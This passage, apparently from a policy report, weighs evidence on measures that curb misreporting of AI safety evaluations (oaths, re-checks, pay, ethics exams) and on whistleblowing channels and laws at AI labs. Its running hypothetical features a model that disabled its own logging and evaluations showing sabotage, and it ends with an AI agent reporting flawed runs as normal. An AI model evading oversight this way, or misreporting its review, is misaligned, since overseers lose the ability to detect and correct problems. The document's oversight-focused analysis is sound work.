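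The most effective oath only replaced the promise of honest information "in this study" with one about reporting "my final income from the sorting task". The researchers estimated its effect at 8.5 points, or 7.4 after adjusting for the likelihood that the best of 21 results was partly lucky. However, none of the more elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain promise after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Specific wording is therefore a sensible choice, but its advantage over a plain promise isn't established.

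Intuition is a poor guide to choosing an oath's wording. The researchers who designed and selected the oaths also predicted how well each would work, and their predictions had almost no correlation with the results (0.07). Players declared slightly more when they took the oath right before reporting (87.4%) than when they took it before the sorting task (85.0%). Retyping an oath was no better than ticking a box on average, but with the most effective wording, players who retyped it declared 92.4% and those who ticked a box declared 86.9%.

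These results don't conflict with the failure of signing first. Everyone in the signing-first studies signed, whereas the megastudy compared people who made a promise with people who didn't.

Some readers will be wary of the megastudy because two of its co-authors, Dan Ariely and Nina Mazar, also co-authored the retracted paper on signing first. But its data are public, the researchers preregistered the analysis, and they randomized participants individually. According to its contributions list, Zickfeld managed and analyzed the data. The megastudy lacks a direct replication and a test at work. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioral economist who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that researchers need to repeat the results in other cultures and in the field.

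Earlier studies suggested a larger effect. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis of 121 articles, found that oaths and pledges increased honesty by a Hedges' g of 0.27. Publication bias probably inflates that figure, and the lowest corrected estimate Zickfeld and colleagues cite is 0.14. An earlier version by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, *Committed Dishonesty*, put the effect at 0.32 in published studies and 0.08 in unpublished ones.

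Field studies of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results. A co-author's note in Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* lists several papers in which oaths reduced cheating and one, by Cagala and colleagues (2021), in which they increased it. One possible reason for the increase is that people who resent being told what to do sometimes do the opposite.

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which future managers played a sender-receiver game. Those offered a truth-telling oath sent dishonest messages 41% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07, in a one-sided test for a reduction). The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the receiver than against lies that benefited both players. An engineer who softens a report so that the whole team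 can ship on time is telling a lie closer to the second kind, so an oath may do less to prevent it.

A lab could ask writers to retype a short pledge just before completing the results section, such as "I will state how many runs I excluded and why." A tester who had discarded 40 runs that showed sabotage would then have to break a specific promise to submit the report without mentioning them. The pledge is worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but a lab shouldn't rely on it.

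### Loyalty to colleagues and to a mission

In the same meta-analysis, commitment to honesty made people more honest, but commitment to other individuals or groups made them less honest (g = −0.17, compared with −0.22 in the earlier version). The second result is unwelcome for labs that cultivate team spirit. In the die-roll task, these effects are equivalent to an oath lowering the average claim by about 0.5 points and commitment to others raising it by about 0.3.

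In the earlier version, dishonesty increased when experimenters created this commitment by making people feel part of a group (−0.24), having them work on a joint task (−0.19), or having a partner invest effort (−0.16). These estimates are too close together to rank reliably. Competition seemed to increase dishonesty further, although few studies included it. Three-quarters of the participants were undergraduates.

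Later experiments cast doubt on whether loyalty does harm. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven preregistered online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, Mexico and the United States. An odds ratio below 1 means less dishonesty than among people with neither an oath nor a partner.

| Commitment | Odds ratio for dishonesty | 95% confidence interval |
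|---|---|---|
| Honesty oath | 0.79 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Another person | 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.20 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.06 |

Commitment to another person had no clear effect on its own, perhaps partly because the studies were online, where strangers have little reason to feel loyal. In the earlier version of the meta-analysis, the effect was also weaker online (−0.10) than in laboratories (−0.20) or in the field (−0.46).

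The last row is more relevant to a lab. The oath lost most of its benefit when people also had a partner, so it may work least well in close teams where a softened report helps every member.

None of this shows that loyalty to a mission makes people dishonest. Of the 219 results in the earlier meta-analysis, 156 concerned commitment to individuals and 46 concerned oaths, which leaves at most 17 for organizations, countries and everything else. A mission could plausibly make people either less or more candid. Someone who believes their lab must build powerful AI before a less careful rival has a reason to play down a problem, while someone who thinks the mission is to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to report it in full.

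Labs would be prudent to have someone outside the team sign off on a safety report if the team's release depends on it. They don't need to discourage friendships at work, which have their own benefits. When managers talk about the mission, they could also describe an accurate report that delayed a launch as serving that mission, though nobody has tested whether this helps.

### Ethics exams and codes of conduct

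The best evidence on ethics training comes from US investment advisers. Until the end of 2009, 80% of the Series 66, one of their qualifying exams, covered rules and ethics, and the rest covered technical material. In 2010 the split became 50-50. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about 25% less likely to commit misconduct.

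The study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Mendoza College of Business. In the earlier study of mergers, 1.80% of advisers committed misconduct over three years. A 25% reduction from that rate would mean four or five fewer offenders per 1,000 advisers.

The exam may have changed what advisers considered acceptable as well as what they knew. Walsh explains in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT's business school, that the difference also appeared for fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without taking an exam. The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers. Advisers with a record of misconduct, or at firms where misconduct was common, often showed no effect.

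However, the comparison wasn't randomized, so people who qualified before 2010 may differ from later entrants in ways it missed, particularly since a financial crisis had just changed the industry. The training was also a professional exam that people had to study for and could fail. An annual slideshow with a quiz is much weaker training, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to it.

A lab could apply this evidence to new hires by having them work through real incident reports, including some misleading ones, and pass a test on them before they can sign an evaluation. Training existing staff may achieve less, especially on a team where softened reports are already normal.

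Ethics training could also lead people to quit. Advisers who had passed the ethics-heavy exam were more likely to leave employers with scandals, and their departures predicted future scandals. A lab that trains its staff well but ignores their reports might lose those staff. If several of them leave the same team, the lab has a reason to look at that team's reports.

The causal evidence on codes of conduct is more limited, and the best of it is indirect. The exam tested rules as well as ethics, so it suggests that learning rules can matter when people have to study them. In the megastudy, the oath that called misreporting forbidden worked well, as did the one that specifically mentioned reporting income. But the researchers asked everyone who saw a rule to make a promise too, so it isn't clear which changed behavior.

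A code is still necessary, because nobody can enforce a rule that doesn't exist. It should name particular acts rather than give general instructions such as "Act with integrity." If the rule is "Report every excluded run and the reason for excluding it," an engineer knows what to write, and a reviewer can check the report against the logs.

### Checking some reports at random

People lie less when someone can observe the true outcome, as Gerlach and colleagues note in their review of earlier experiments. But observation alone doesn't prevent misreporting: the computer in the tax game recorded what every player earned, yet 31% of players without an oath underreported because they faced no consequences for it.

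Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, tested checks with consequences at a telemarketing company. They varied how closely the company monitored its callers, who did their normal jobs under their usual managers. When monitoring fell, a significant fraction of callers cheated more, behaving like what the researchers call "rational cheaters", who cheat when they stand to gain from it. Many others did not change their behavior.

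The callers who took advantage of lax monitoring tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that in a survey with 156 responses, those with below-median attitudes toward the company logged 79% more bad calls. These findings suggest that a lab should not expect checks to replace decent management, though they don't prove that unfair treatment causes cheating. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, and people who cheat may look for reasons to resent their employer.

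For a rational cheater, a false report is worthwhile if

gain from the false report > chance of a check × chance that the check finds it × loss if caught

If a lab re-checks 20% of its reports and each check has an 80% chance of catching a false one, a false report has a 16% chance of discovery. To deter someone who weighs the expected gain against the expected loss, the loss from being caught would have to be more than about six times the gain. Re-checking half the reports would lower that to 2.5 times. A lab that checks more often can therefore use milder penalties, and milder penalties also make honest mistakes less frightening.

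The choice of checker matters too. Many organizations require two people to approve sensitive work, but Zickfeld and colleagues point out that this can increase dishonesty if the two become partners in it. A lab should therefore choose a re-checker from another team who has access to the raw logs and gains nothing from the release. Explaining how the lab chooses which reports to check also helps. Software teams became more defensive when auditors seemed unfair to them, and choosing reports at random at least shows teams that nobody has singled them out.

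Penalties should fall on individuals rather than groups. In *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, 49 economics students reported an average roll of 4.18. The experimenters canceled the payment, asked them to roll again, and threatened to fine nearly everyone if the group's average was still above 3.5. The average rose to 5.02, and the share of sixes rose from 30% to 55%. In a second group of 57 students, who got the same feedback but no threat, the average barely changed (4.21 to 4.35).

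This happened because a student who added one point to a roll earned 10 shekels more but raised the fine by only about 0.2 shekels per person. Anyone who expected classmates to cheat would also lose money by staying honest. The experiment had one session per condition, so a few outspoken students could have produced the whole difference. But a lab that cut an entire team's bonus after finding one false report would create a similar incentive, and it would give teammates a new reason not to expose false reports.

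### Paying the same for a bad result

Pay can encourage misreporting even when nobody intends it to. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* compared a fixed wage with pay based on workers' performance relative to one another, in a field experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Relative pay raised productivity but also caused "considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers". A lab that ranks its researchers against one another for bonuses uses a similar pay scheme.

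Shrinking a bonus may not help much. Gerlach and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether larger rewards lead to more lying, and in the box experiment very high payoffs reduced it. By contrast, if the reward no longer depends on the result, a false report earns nothing.

An evaluator would get the same rating and bonus for a careful report whether it blocks a launch or clears it. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date would have to set that rating. Paying a bounty for each problem found is riskier, since it would reward people for exaggerating weak evidence.

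Nobody has tested this in an AI lab, and it would leave a large incentive in place, because employees who own shares still gain from a successful release whatever happens to their bonus. It may therefore be more realistic to change the pay of the few people who write and approve safety reports than to remove everyone's financial interest.

### Telling staff how honest their colleagues are

If people lie partly because they think everyone does, accurate figures on honesty might make them more honest. One oath in the megastudy stated that 89% of participants in similar studies had reported honestly. Of the players who took it, 23.4% underreported, compared with 31.3% of those with no oath. But a plain promise without the statistic reduced the rate to 27.5%. Declared income was 1.7 percentage points higher with the statistic than with the plain promise, but this difference was not significant.

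The 89% figure also overstated honesty in this experiment, where only 69% of players without an oath were fully honest. A lab has to use its own figure, and few labs have one. Learning the true figures seems to have made some players in the dice and box experiments less honest, so this measure is worth considering only if a lab has found that its staff underestimate one another's honesty.

### The measures ranked

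The ranking below compares measures for reducing misreporting. Researchers measured the effects in different ways, so the ranking rests on judgement about the evidence and about how well each measure suits safety reports.

| Rank | Measure | Effect | Replication record | Tested at work? | Fit to safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random re-checks by another team | Some callers cheated more when monitoring fell, many did not | One field experiment, with support from laboratory studies | Yes, in telemarketing | Good if raw logs exist |
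| 2 | Pay that doesn't depend on the result | Relative pay caused considerable cheating compared with a fixed wage | One field experiment, mixed evidence on the size of rewards | Indirectly, with callers to donors | Good, but shares remain an incentive |
| 3 | Specific oath just before reporting | 18.5% underreported, compared with 31.3% without an oath | Good for oaths in general, not for this wording | Mixed or null field results | Good and very cheap, perhaps weaker in close teams |
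| 4 | Ethics exam that people can fail | About 25% less misconduct | One large study, not randomized | Yes, with investment advisers | Best for new staff |
| 5 | Code that names particular acts | Unknown on its own | No direct test | No | Needed to make checks and oaths specific |
| 6 | Correcting beliefs about colleagues | 1.7 points more income declared than with a plain oath, not significant | Mixed | No | Only if staff are too pessimistic |
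| Failed | Moral reminders | d = −0.04 | Failed in 19 laboratories | No | None |
| Failed | Signing first | No effect | Failed, and the journal retracted the original | Yes, but with fabricated data | None |

The figures for oaths are more precise, but re-checks rank first because they correct the false reports they find, even if they deter nobody. When an oath fails, the lab is left with a false promise as well as a false report. The table omits a manager's own example and a team's psychological safety because the studies of them address different questions.

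### A team that files 200 reports a year

Suppose a team files 200 evaluation reports a year and 5% of them, or 10, are false. The 5% is an assumption, since no lab has published such a rate.

Based on the megastudy's figures, 24.8% of all players who took an oath underreported, compared with 31.3% of those who didn't, a reduction of about a fifth. If an oath reduced the team's misreporting by the same proportion, it would prevent about 2 of the 10 false reports. The most effective wording cut the rate by 41%, and the same reduction on the team would prevent about 4.

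This assumes that people who falsify safety reports respond like people who hide a few pence. They may well be more determined, because they have more to gain. The best oath also nearly halved the share of players who declared no income at all, from 9.4% to 4.8%, which is slightly reassuring.

For the re-checks, suppose another team examines 40 reports chosen at random and detects 80% of the false ones among them. On average, it would examine 2 of the 10 false reports and correct 1.6. In about one year in six it would catch none, so a year without corrections would not show that all the reports were accurate.

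Deterrence could matter more than detection. If knowing about the re-checks stopped 3 of the 10 false reports, the checkers would catch about 1.1 of the remaining 7, so about 4 would be prevented or caught. The 3 is a guess, though the telemarketing experiment supports the idea that knowing about checks deters some people.

| Measure | False reports prevented or corrected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Average oath | 2.1 |
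| Most effective oath | 4.1 |
| Re-checking 40 reports, nobody deterred | 1.6 |
| Re-checking 40 reports, 3 false reports deterred | 4.1 |
| Average oath, then the same re-checks | 5.3 |

The last row assumes that the oath prevents about 2 false reports, and that the re-checks then deter 30% of the other 8 and catch 16% of those still made. The combined effect could be smaller if the two measures influence the same people.

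The oath takes each person a few minutes a year. If each re-check takes a day, 40 of them would take one person about two months of working time. A lab with no budget for checking should start with the oath, but the re-checks are well worth two months of work if a single false report could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Now suppose the 200 reports are all accurate, but the team is withholding 10 other problems it knows about. Re-checking the reports would find none of them, because the reports contain nothing false to correct. An oath on the form would also fail, since people who stay silent never open the form.

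The checkers would have to sample test runs instead. If they examined a random fifth of all runs and still caught 80% of the problems in them, they would find 1.6 of the 10 on average. This would take much more work. A team that does ten runs for every report has 2,000 runs a year, so a fifth is 400 re-checks instead of 40. The checkers would probably also miss more, because they would have no report describing what to look for.

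An oath could be more useful if the lab changed the question and asked each employee, every three months, whether they know of a safety problem that nobody has reported. Anyone hiding a problem would then have to lie, and most people seem less willing to lie than to say nothing. If this worked as well as the average oath, it would reveal about 2 of the 10 problems, but nobody has tested whether oaths reduce silence.

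For withholding, pay moves to the top of the ranking because a bonus that depends on a launch rewards silence as much as false reporting. Re-checks of filed reports move to the bottom.

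## Setting up reporting channels and legal protection

Oaths and re-checks do little about a problem that nobody has written down. The engineer with three odd transcripts would normally take them to the research lead. If the lead dismisses them, or asked for a vague write-up, the engineer needs someone else to tell and some assurance of keeping their job. A lab can set up another reporting channel on its own, but protecting the engineer's job also depends on the law.

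### Companies whose staff use the hotline more

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports employees made through internal channels at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, covering over 900 companies. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The effect on lawsuits is small. A company that would otherwise face 25 lawsuits would face about 24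 the next year.

The direction of the relationship is more informative than its size. As with drug errors in hospitals, a high count may reflect willingness to report. If it mainly reflected how much goes wrong, the companies with the most reports should have had more lawsuits, not fewer. Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before they reach court. They also found no sign that more employees went to regulators at companies with heavily used internal reporting systems.

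The study can't show that opening a hotline prevents lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less, so good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. The reports were about matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, which are easier to recognize than a model learning to avoid oversight. The evidence is good enough that a board shouldn't treat a rise in reports as bad news, but a lab can't use it to estimate how much a hotline would improve safety.

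According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the reporting system exists. The argument is sound, though NAVEX sells hotlines and so has an interest in making it. Directors who see no safety reports for a quarter should find out whether staff know where to send one.

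### Who can report, and about what

A reporting channel should be open to anyone likely to see a problem, which at an AI lab includes outside evaluators and contractors who read transcripts. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, but to former employees only where EU law requires it.

According to a footnote about misconduct, contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If contractors think this also applies to model behavior, a contractor who notices a disabled log would first report it to a staffing agency, which can't examine the model and may not want to annoy its client. Opening the channel to more people would bring in more weak reports as well as more good ones, and nobody has measured the proportion of each in an AI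 lab.

OpenAI accepts reports of misconduct and of AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The second category matters because a safety concern, such as one raised by odd model transcripts, may not involve a broken rule. Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

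A narrow scope keeps a safety channel from filling up with disputes about pay. But it also makes engineers decide whether a rule was broken before they report, and doubt is already one of the reasons people stay silent. A better channel would let people describe what they saw and have the recipient categorize it.

### Who receives the report, and whether they know who sent it

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, because judging a concern takes a lot of context. That makes sense for most concerns, since a lead can open the relevant transcripts the same afternoon. Staff who are uncomfortable with that route can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line.

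Anthropic's framework sends anonymous reports of noncompliance to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, or to members of the board if the report is about that officer (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). OpenAI's Compliance team can refer a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for employees to take it there themselves if they disagree with the outcome.

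Direct access to the board might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose emails about poor monitoring had already reached top executives. Directors can't hear every technical dispute, though, so this route works best as a second step, after management has replied or failed to reply.

OpenAI says it can't access the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can exchange messages with that person through the Integrity Line. This removes the main practical drawback of an anonymous note, which is that nobody can ask the writer questions. But the line can't hide a reporter's identity when few people could have known the facts. If six people had read the transcripts, the lead has six suspects, and access logs may narrow the list further. A lab that already re-checks runs at random could add the suspicious run to the next batch, so that finding the problem looks routine.

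Anonymity can also weaken a later legal claim. An employee who says that a dismissal was retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew they had made the report, which is hard if they concealed their name. Leaving a dated, sealed record of the report with a lawyer may help.

### Who investigates, and what the reporter hears back

OpenAI's 2024 policy gave its legal team a central role, which AIWI criticized because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. The 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge of coordination. AIWI called this an improvement but still found it unclear how independent Compliance is from lawyers, human resources and executives.

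People who are independent of the team under review often lack the expertise to judge a report. A compliance officer probably can't tell a logging bug from a model avoiding oversight, and the people who can may work alongside the engineer's lead. Compliance could run the case and choose a technical reviewer from another team who gains nothing from the release, as with random re-checks.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask about retaliation. AIWI praised these timelines, but the policy sets them out only for misconduct. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but gives no deadline. It also states that the review is not a formal investigation.

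That review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This is close to a test of candor, and it should catch a lead who withheld the transcripts from the Safety Advisory Group, but it would not overturn a reckless decision by people who had read everything.

OpenAI sets no deadline for responding to an engineer who reports a strange result, but an engineer who accuses a colleague of deliberately breaking a safety policy gets an investigation and an update within a month. This gives someone who wants a prompt answer a reason to make an accusation. OpenAI could fix this by applying the same deadlines to both kinds of report.

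California law requires companies to give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries of reports and responses to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's policy, though the company may do both in practice. No experiment has tested how quickly a lab should respond to a report.

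Even monthly updates are too slow for an emergency. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face came only four days later. Urgent reports should go through the company's escalation protocol, or to Compliance if that fails.

### When a report can leave the company

OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and don't have to notify the company. Its examples include regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, but not METR or any other private evaluator.

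The same policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. It dates from January 2026, well before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, but it doesn't explain which conversations with evaluators are authorized, so we can't tell from it whether the researchers broke a clear rule.

AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before raising them, even internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95% of people who report concerns do so internally first, they would make up 95% of the cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. The advice is still sensible, because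 legal protection can depend on whom a person tells first.

A lab has good reasons to prefer internal reports, including speed and the protection of trade secrets. But requiring staff to report internally first gives advance notice to a manager who wants to hide a problem. A lab can avoid this by encouraging internal reports while leaving staff free to report outside.

### Paying people to report

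The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the matter internally. That figure is relevant to the worry that employees will skip internal channels to claim a reward.

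This suggests that rewards don't necessarily stop employees from reporting internally. However, the figure covers only successful claimants, and the SEC's rules favor internal reporting. An employee who tells the company first and the SEC within 120 days keeps the earlier date when claiming an award. The figure also doesn't compare internal reports before and after rewards became available, which would show whether some reports had moved outside the company.

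There is some evidence that rewards bring in more reports. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales' study of corporate fraud, employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. But the gap may also arise because employees can recognize fraud more easily in health care.

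Paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines, as the SEC does, would probably do less for AI safety than it does for securities enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A whistleblower's share would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, compared with the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. If the dangerous conduct is legal, there is no fine to share. Guaranteeing that people who report problems keep their equity would remove more of the financial cost of speaking up, and it wouldn't pay anyone to exaggerate.

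### What the companies have published

Two assessments from 2025 reached very different conclusions about the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how each company manages catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was "speak-up culture", meaning commitments to let staff report problems without retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* scored whistleblowing policies. The table gives the institute's overall averages on what appears to be a ten-point scale.

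| Company | Speak-up score for the framework | Whistleblowing policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 4.7 |
| Microsoft | 75% | Not scored |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 4.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 4.9 (for Google) |
| Meta | 10% or less | 2.2 |

OpenAI scored only 25% in the first column because its framework contained no promise against retaliation. That score is misleading on its own, since OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns does contain one. xAI's framework, by contrast, promises protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but its whistleblowing policy got almost no credit.

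Anthropic's 90% score reflects anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Microsoft's framework relies on its existing channels, which allow anonymous reports and protect the people who make them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

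The scores are also out of date for the two companies that have published most. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a November survey, Anthropic and xAI both said they had policies but kept them private. By late January 2026, Anthropic had published its policy on noncompliance, and OpenAI had expanded its own from 3 pages to 13. AIWI judged that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs.

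When a company publishes its reporting policy, staff can see whom to contact and can quote the policy if a manager objects. Outsiders can also notice when the company weakens a promise. But a published policy can't show whether anyone uses the channel or what happens to those who do. OpenAI already had its anonymous hotline when some of the "Right to Warn" signers said they feared retaliation.

A company's promise not to retaliate may have more legal force in its safety framework than in a staff policy. AIWI points out that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, because most US technology companies keep the right to dismiss employees at will. SB 53, however, lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

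Labs could make their policies more informative by publishing yearly figures, such as how many safety concerns they received, how long people typically waited for an answer, and how many reports changed a decision.

### Who the law protects

The table compares the main laws and proposals on four tests. One is whether they protect people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, a gap that the "Right to Warn" signers complained about.

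| Law or proposal | Contractors? | Lawful but dangerous conduct? | Models never released? | Talking to a private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes | No |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, individuals | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Only if it may breach EU law | Uncertain | Only in rare cases |
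| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Unclear | Yes, for systemic risks | Partly | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | No |

Under SB 53, an employee can report a danger even if the developer's conduct is lawful. CalMatters' summary of the bill describes this as a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The danger has to come from the developer's activities, so the model doesn't need to be on sale. The act also forbids materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published safety report is misleading has a clear violation to report.

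The act's weakness is its narrow eligibility. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments limited protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include an on-call responder or a safety researcher, but it may not include an engineer who trains models and comes across a few odd transcripts. Contractors aren't covered. AIWI thinks OpenAI may treat all its employees as covered, because the company's policy doesn't restrict who can use the anonymous channel, but a court wouldn't have to accept that interpretation.

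The threshold is also hard to meet early on. The act defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An early sign of trouble, such as three disabled logs, falls some way short of that, so employees who report problems early have the least certain protection.

SB 53 helps employees who have to prove retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, a covered employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must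 then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York legislature passed its law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 without the whistleblower section that an earlier draft contained. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which also covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and it isn't limited to people with safety jobs. An engineer on a training team may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

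### What the European rules add

The EU's whistleblower directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, as U4 notes. The people it protects include contractors, job applicants and former employees. They can report directly to an authority. In limited circumstances they can also go to the public, for example if the danger is imminent or earlier reports produced no suitable action. But the report has to concern a possible breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. It is less clear how this applies to a model that a company uses internally and never puts on the European market.

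The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it anonymously and receive replies through a secure inbox. The European Commission said that from August 2, 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but the directive would do little for them if their American employer then fired them.

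The code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its suggested signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people actively use, yearly reminders about the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. The code rightly treats use of a channel as a good sign, but these are examples rather than separate duties, so a company could meet the commitment without doing all of them. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined.

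### Evaluators inside the companies

No law in the table clearly protects an employee for telling METR about a problem. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A safety researcher who warned the attorney general about a catastrophic risk would have a strong claim to protection, but the act would not cover the same warning sent to METR. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators, though a safe harbor would not necessarily help employees who talk to those evaluators.

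This gap will matter more as labs bring in more outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) describes a September accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Many employees could soon be answering auditors' questions without knowing whether the law protects their answers. A lab could deal with much of this by promising, in its contract with the auditor, to treat employees' answers like reports to Compliance.

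The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect contractors and cover reports of dangers from developing or using AI, including dangers from models that are never released. It had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to expand the existing proposals. Three broader bills would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which by itself would do little for an employee worried about a model that stays inside the lab. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

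The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The engineer with three transcripts could then consult an on-site expert who is also a public official. OpenAI already promises not to retaliate against good-faith reports to government bodies authorized to receive them, so talking to such an evaluator could be safer than talking to METR.

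The final text would have to name these evaluators as people who can receive reports, and let staff approach them without telling the company. If staff needed approval first, as they now do to contact Apollo's team at OpenAI, the engineer would gain little. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it soon, labs would have to rely on their own channels until at least the middle of 2028.

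## Checking safety reports when AI agents did the work

Reporting channels and legal protection help employees who know about a problem. But suppose the engineer has an AI agent read the 200 transcripts, the agent reports that every run was normal, and the engineer passes this on in good faith. Nobody has hidden anything, yet the research lead still doesn't learn that a model disabled its logging three times.

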